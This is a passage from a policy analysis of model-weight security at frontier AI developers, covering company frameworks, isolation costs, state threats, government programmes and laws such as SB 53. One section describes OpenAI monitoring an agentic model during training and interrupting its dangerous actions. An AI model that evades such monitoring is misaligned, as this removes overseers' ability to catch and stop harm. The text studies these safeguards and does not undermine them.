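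Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. It had originally committed to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For models that can automate AI research, the policy recommends security roughly in line with SL4 across the industry, but Anthropic does not promise to reach that level alone. It argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace of development.

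The argument is stronger for slowing development than for protecting weights. A company that secures its own weights reduces the risk from its own model whether or not its rivals do the same. But security takes time and money, so competition still gives each company a reason to do less.

Anthropic and the Task Force also disagree about what security level a company should aim for when it is close to automating its own research. The Task Force designed SL5 for that point, whereas Anthropic recommends about SL4. Anthropic thinks its systems could plausibly automate or greatly accelerate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, at least a year before the Task Force expects SL5 to be available to anyone.

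#### OpenAI and the others

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two risk thresholds. At High, the company must have adequate safeguards before it deploys a model. At Critical, it also needs them during development, because a model could cause severe harm without reaching the public. But *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that the framework did not specify what those safeguards would be.

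OpenAI has since described measures for Astra, a model with advanced hacking abilities. It monitors Astra for dangerous actions whenever the model works as an agent, including during training and testing, and can interrupt it. This monitoring addresses a threat from inside the cluster, but is less informative about whether a foreign intelligence service could copy the weights. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a separate chapter on managing security risk.

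The table compares these commitments with the frameworks that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published in 2025. The 2025 entries may be out of date because companies revise such documents often. Anthropic, for example, issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026.

| Developer | Security goal | Attackers it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Strong protection against most attackers for ASL-3 models | States, sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders |
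| OpenAI | Adequate safeguards before deployment at High, and during development at Critical | Not defined by type of attacker |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | SL2 for models that could help cause mass casualties, rising to SL4 for automated AI research | At SL2, organised criminals, insiders and states |
| Meta (2025) | At its highest risk threshold, protection as far as is feasible and commercially practicable | Not defined by type of attacker |
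| xAI (2025) | Enough protection to stop a motivated non-state attacker | States |

In 2025, Nevo criticised DeepMind's SL2 goal because it would not stop criminal syndicates or insiders. The criticism is fair for weapons-related models, but DeepMind set higher goals for models that could speed up AI research.

#### What outsiders have checked

None of these promises includes an independent test of weight security. Anthropic commissions an outside review about once a year, but it covers whether the company followed its own procedures, not whether the protections work. The company must also get an outside review of a risk report if the report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version leaves out important information. The policy requires those reviewers to have expertise in testing models for dangerous abilities, but not in breaking into data centres.

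OpenAI said it would let government agencies and selected safety organisations test Astra. The tests would measure what the model can do, not whether someone can steal it.

Most of the public evidence from outside the companies concerns failures, such as Hacktron's break-in at OpenAI. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report describes another case, probably the contractor incident reported that April. A few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get an access key and used models outside their assigned work. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the route stayed open for several weeks until an outsider tipped the company off. Anthropic then contained the incident within 90 minutes, and nobody took any weights. The quick response is encouraging, but the company did not find the problem itself.

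### What isolation costs in research speed

The strongest practical objection to SL5 is that isolation would slow research, though we still have only opinions about how much. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within the next one to two years. It postponed the first phase of its isolation project from May to September so staff could work on ordinary security improvements.

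By October the company had built prototype environments and run workloads in them to measure the loss of productivity, but it did not publish the result. It had also done little on the matching physical security, so it could measure how much disconnected computers slowed work, but not the effect of escorts, shielded rooms and phone bans. The company plans to run some models in isolated environments soon, which suggests that its engineers found the idea workable, at least for finished models.

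OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. So a leading developer will sometimes accept a delay for safety. But the pause covered monitoring and alignment as well as security, so it doesn't show how much an air gap alone would slow development.

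A simple calculation shows why a real figure would matter. Suppose a company is L months ahead of a foreign rival, and a theft would wipe out the whole lead. Isolation slows the company's research by a fraction s for T months and reduces the chance of theft by r. On average, it saves more of the lead than it costs if:

r × L > s × T

If a year of isolation slows work by 10 percent, it delays progress by 1.2 months. For a developer with a six-month lead, isolation would then be worthwhile only if it reduced the chance of theft by more than 20 percentage points. With a 30 percent slowdown, the delay would be 3.6 months and the reduction would have to be more than 60 points.

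These numbers are invented, and the formula covers only the race between developers. A stolen model could also help someone build weapons or attack computer systems, which makes protection more valuable. Still, a company that measured a 5 percent slowdown from isolation would have little excuse for refusing it on grounds of speed. If the slowdown were 40 percent, the company would have a serious case for isolating only its most dangerous work.

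Anthropic could settle much of this by publishing how long the same research tasks took inside and outside its prototype, without revealing what the tasks were.

### The case that states will get in anyway

Some of RAND's experts thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Sceptics point out that model weights can't simply be locked away, because thousands of machines need to read them every day. Engineers also keep changing the code around the weights, and a state needs only one mistake to get in. IAPS, which supports stronger data-centre security, acknowledges that foreign attackers frequently breach even high-security government systems.

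Sceptics also doubt that companies would carry out a plan as strict as SL5. A company that finds real isolation too disruptive may build something weaker, still call it SL5 and claim it is equivalent. The Task Force's draft is vulnerable to this because it lets companies approve their own buildings.

Both arguments are reasons to distrust a promise of perfect security, but RAND's definition of SL5 requires only a plausible defence against most top-priority attacks. Delay also has value because models go out of date. If a state had an 80 percent chance of stealing a model within two years, with the same risk every month, its chance in the first six months would be:

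1 − 0.2^(1/4) ≈ 0.33

A model stolen at the end of the second year might already be less capable than several newer ones. But attackers who stay hidden in the system could take each new model as soon as it is finished.

The sceptics propose preparing for theft instead. A developer could keep detailed weapons knowledge out of the training data and give its models to vaccine makers and network defenders before anyone else. Governments could restrict the supply of chips that a thief would need to run many copies. These measures are worthwhile even if the security works. But nobody can recall a copied file, and a state that wants the model for its own AI research may care little about missing weapons knowledge.

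The disagreement matters most for how to spend the last part of the budget. Protection against criminals and ordinary insiders is useful whichever side is right, and it is not clear that the leading developers have finished it. The sceptics have a stronger case against delaying other safety work to build a complete SL5 site, particularly while nobody knows how much the site would slow research or how often attackers would still succeed.

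### Nevo's national sprint

Nevo argues that companies will not protect their models enough without government help. If a foreign state plants a backdoor in a model to use in a future war, the public may suffer badly, but the developer's current profits are unaffected. A company that spends heavily on security also falls behind competitors that do not.

The proposal is a programme of two to three years, led by the White House National Security Council and its science office. Like the Task Force, Nevo wants companies to have the option of SL5 without necessarily having to use it. The work has five parts:

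- **Software.** The NSA would help companies examine their code for flaws, and the defence research agency DARPA would develop ways to rewrite weak software and prove mathematically that important programs behave correctly.
- **Hardware.** The government would share or license its anti-tamper technology, fund new chip protections and map the supply chain. It might also build a reserve of critical parts.
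- **Personnel.** CISA and the Pentagon's vetting agency would design checks for AI staff. This might need exceptions to employment law, for which Nevo cites rules in the nuclear industry as a precedent.
- **Facilities.** The Pentagon or the Department of Energy would study an SL5 data centre, build small pilots and then lead construction at full scale.
- **Operations.** The NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA would attack important AI systems every three months, using unknown software flaws, physical intrusion and insiders' login details. Intelligence agencies would also warn companies about threats.

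The government's attack teams may be the most useful part. A company can hire excellent private testers, but they don't have a state's collection of software flaws that it keeps secret. Quarterly attacks by the government teams would also provide the independent check that company policies now lack.

Nevo gives only one cost, "tens of billions" of dollars for full-scale facilities. At about $4 million a rack, 5,000 racks would cost $20 billion without the building, so much of that sum could be the ordinary price of a large cluster, and the figure doesn't show how much security would add.

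The first pilot sites would run finished models but not train them. In an emergency, they could also hold models that turned out to be dangerous after training. This is a sensible start because a site that only runs finished models is easier to isolate than one that trains them. But a spy could still copy a model during training, before it reached the site.

The government would own the full-scale sites, and private partners would help run them, as they do at the national laboratories. This would make government vetting and counterintelligence much easier to arrange. It would also give officials physical control over some of the most powerful commercial technology in the country. Congress would need to decide who could order a model moved there, who could use it, and how a company could get it back.

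### Which rules make companies do the work

Opponents of regulation are partly right that AI companies already have good reasons to protect themselves. War on the Rocks (2025) describes their argument that developers do not want China to dominate or their own technology to fail, so the government can let them innovate quickly while using export controls to slow China. A company does lose a great deal if someone steals its best model, but other people also bear losses, and the company's incentive is weakest for harms that fall mainly on the public.

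In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) studied how seven US security regimes, including those for nuclear power, chemicals and health care, get companies to comply. They also interviewed experts and reviewed the literature. They found that a working regime needs four things: a capable organisation in charge, clear requirements, a way to check compliance, and penalties or lost benefits for companies that fall short. Regimes that did one of these badly had more gaps in compliance.

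They then compared four approaches for AI developers.

| Approach | Security | Likely compliance | Burden on companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress sets binding standards for high-risk developers | High | High | Heavy |
| Companies must meet standards to sell to the federal government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| An industry body certifies companies | Medium to low | Medium to low | Light |
| Companies regulate themselves and cooperate with government | Low | Low | None imposed |

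In the binding version, a new institute in the Commerce Department would inspect sites, carry out its own attacks and be able to suspend a company's operations. Federal purchasing rules would reach only companies that want government business, and strict rules might drive some of those companies away. An industry body would understand the technical work well but might weaken its requirements to attract members.

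Mitch and colleagues do not say which option is best, because they think the choice should depend on how dangerous advanced AI turns out to be and how well the market deals with the danger. The ratings are their own judgements, so they are more useful for comparing the options than for predicting how many thefts each would prevent.

For SL5, their comparison favours binding rules, the only approach they expect to defend against states. But binding rules alone would not provide companies with intelligence files or state-level testers. The voluntary approach includes access to government vetting and attack teams, so the two would work well together. A law could set the required security level, and government agencies could provide the services that companies cannot buy. Purchasing rules seem a reasonable way to get companies to SL3 in the meantime, because that level relies much less on government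 help.

### What the law requires so far

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for technical standards for high-security AI data centres. NIST's draft of July 2026 was a first step towards them, according to the law firm Wiley's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026). The draft is voluntary and covers only the computing environment.

Voluntary guidance can become compulsory in practice. Wiley notes that federal contractors already have to implement the SP 800-53 catalogue, and says the new guidance could also end up in contracts. It also notes that some states and local governments have imposed moratoriums on new data centres, which could delay secure sites as well as others.

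Members of Congress have proposed more oversight, but no federal law yet requires a frontier developer to protect its weights to a particular security level. State laws mostly require companies to explain what they do. GovAI observes that the companies' voluntary frameworks were a foundation for California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that describes how they protect unreleased model weights from unauthorised changes or transfers by insiders or outsiders. The law doesn't specify which attackers the protection must stop, so a company can comply with a framework that doesn't cover attacks by nation-states. New York's act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires published frameworks. The EU's AI Act goes a little further by requiring "adequate" cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose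 models and their physical infrastructure, but it doesn't set a level such as SL3 or SL4.

SB 53's reporting rules also have a gap. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but a theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign state quietly copied a model for its own researchers, the developer would probably not have to report it. The public record could therefore continue to contain no confirmed thefts even if several had occurred.

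IAPS wants AI data centres to come under federal incident-reporting rules for critical infrastructure. It notes that OpenAI chose not to tell the authorities about its 2023 breach because the company believed the hacker had acted alone. A company may be wrong about that, and intelligence agencies are better able to check. California could fix its rule more simply by requiring developers to report any unauthorised copying of weights, confidentially if necessary, even if no one has been hurt.
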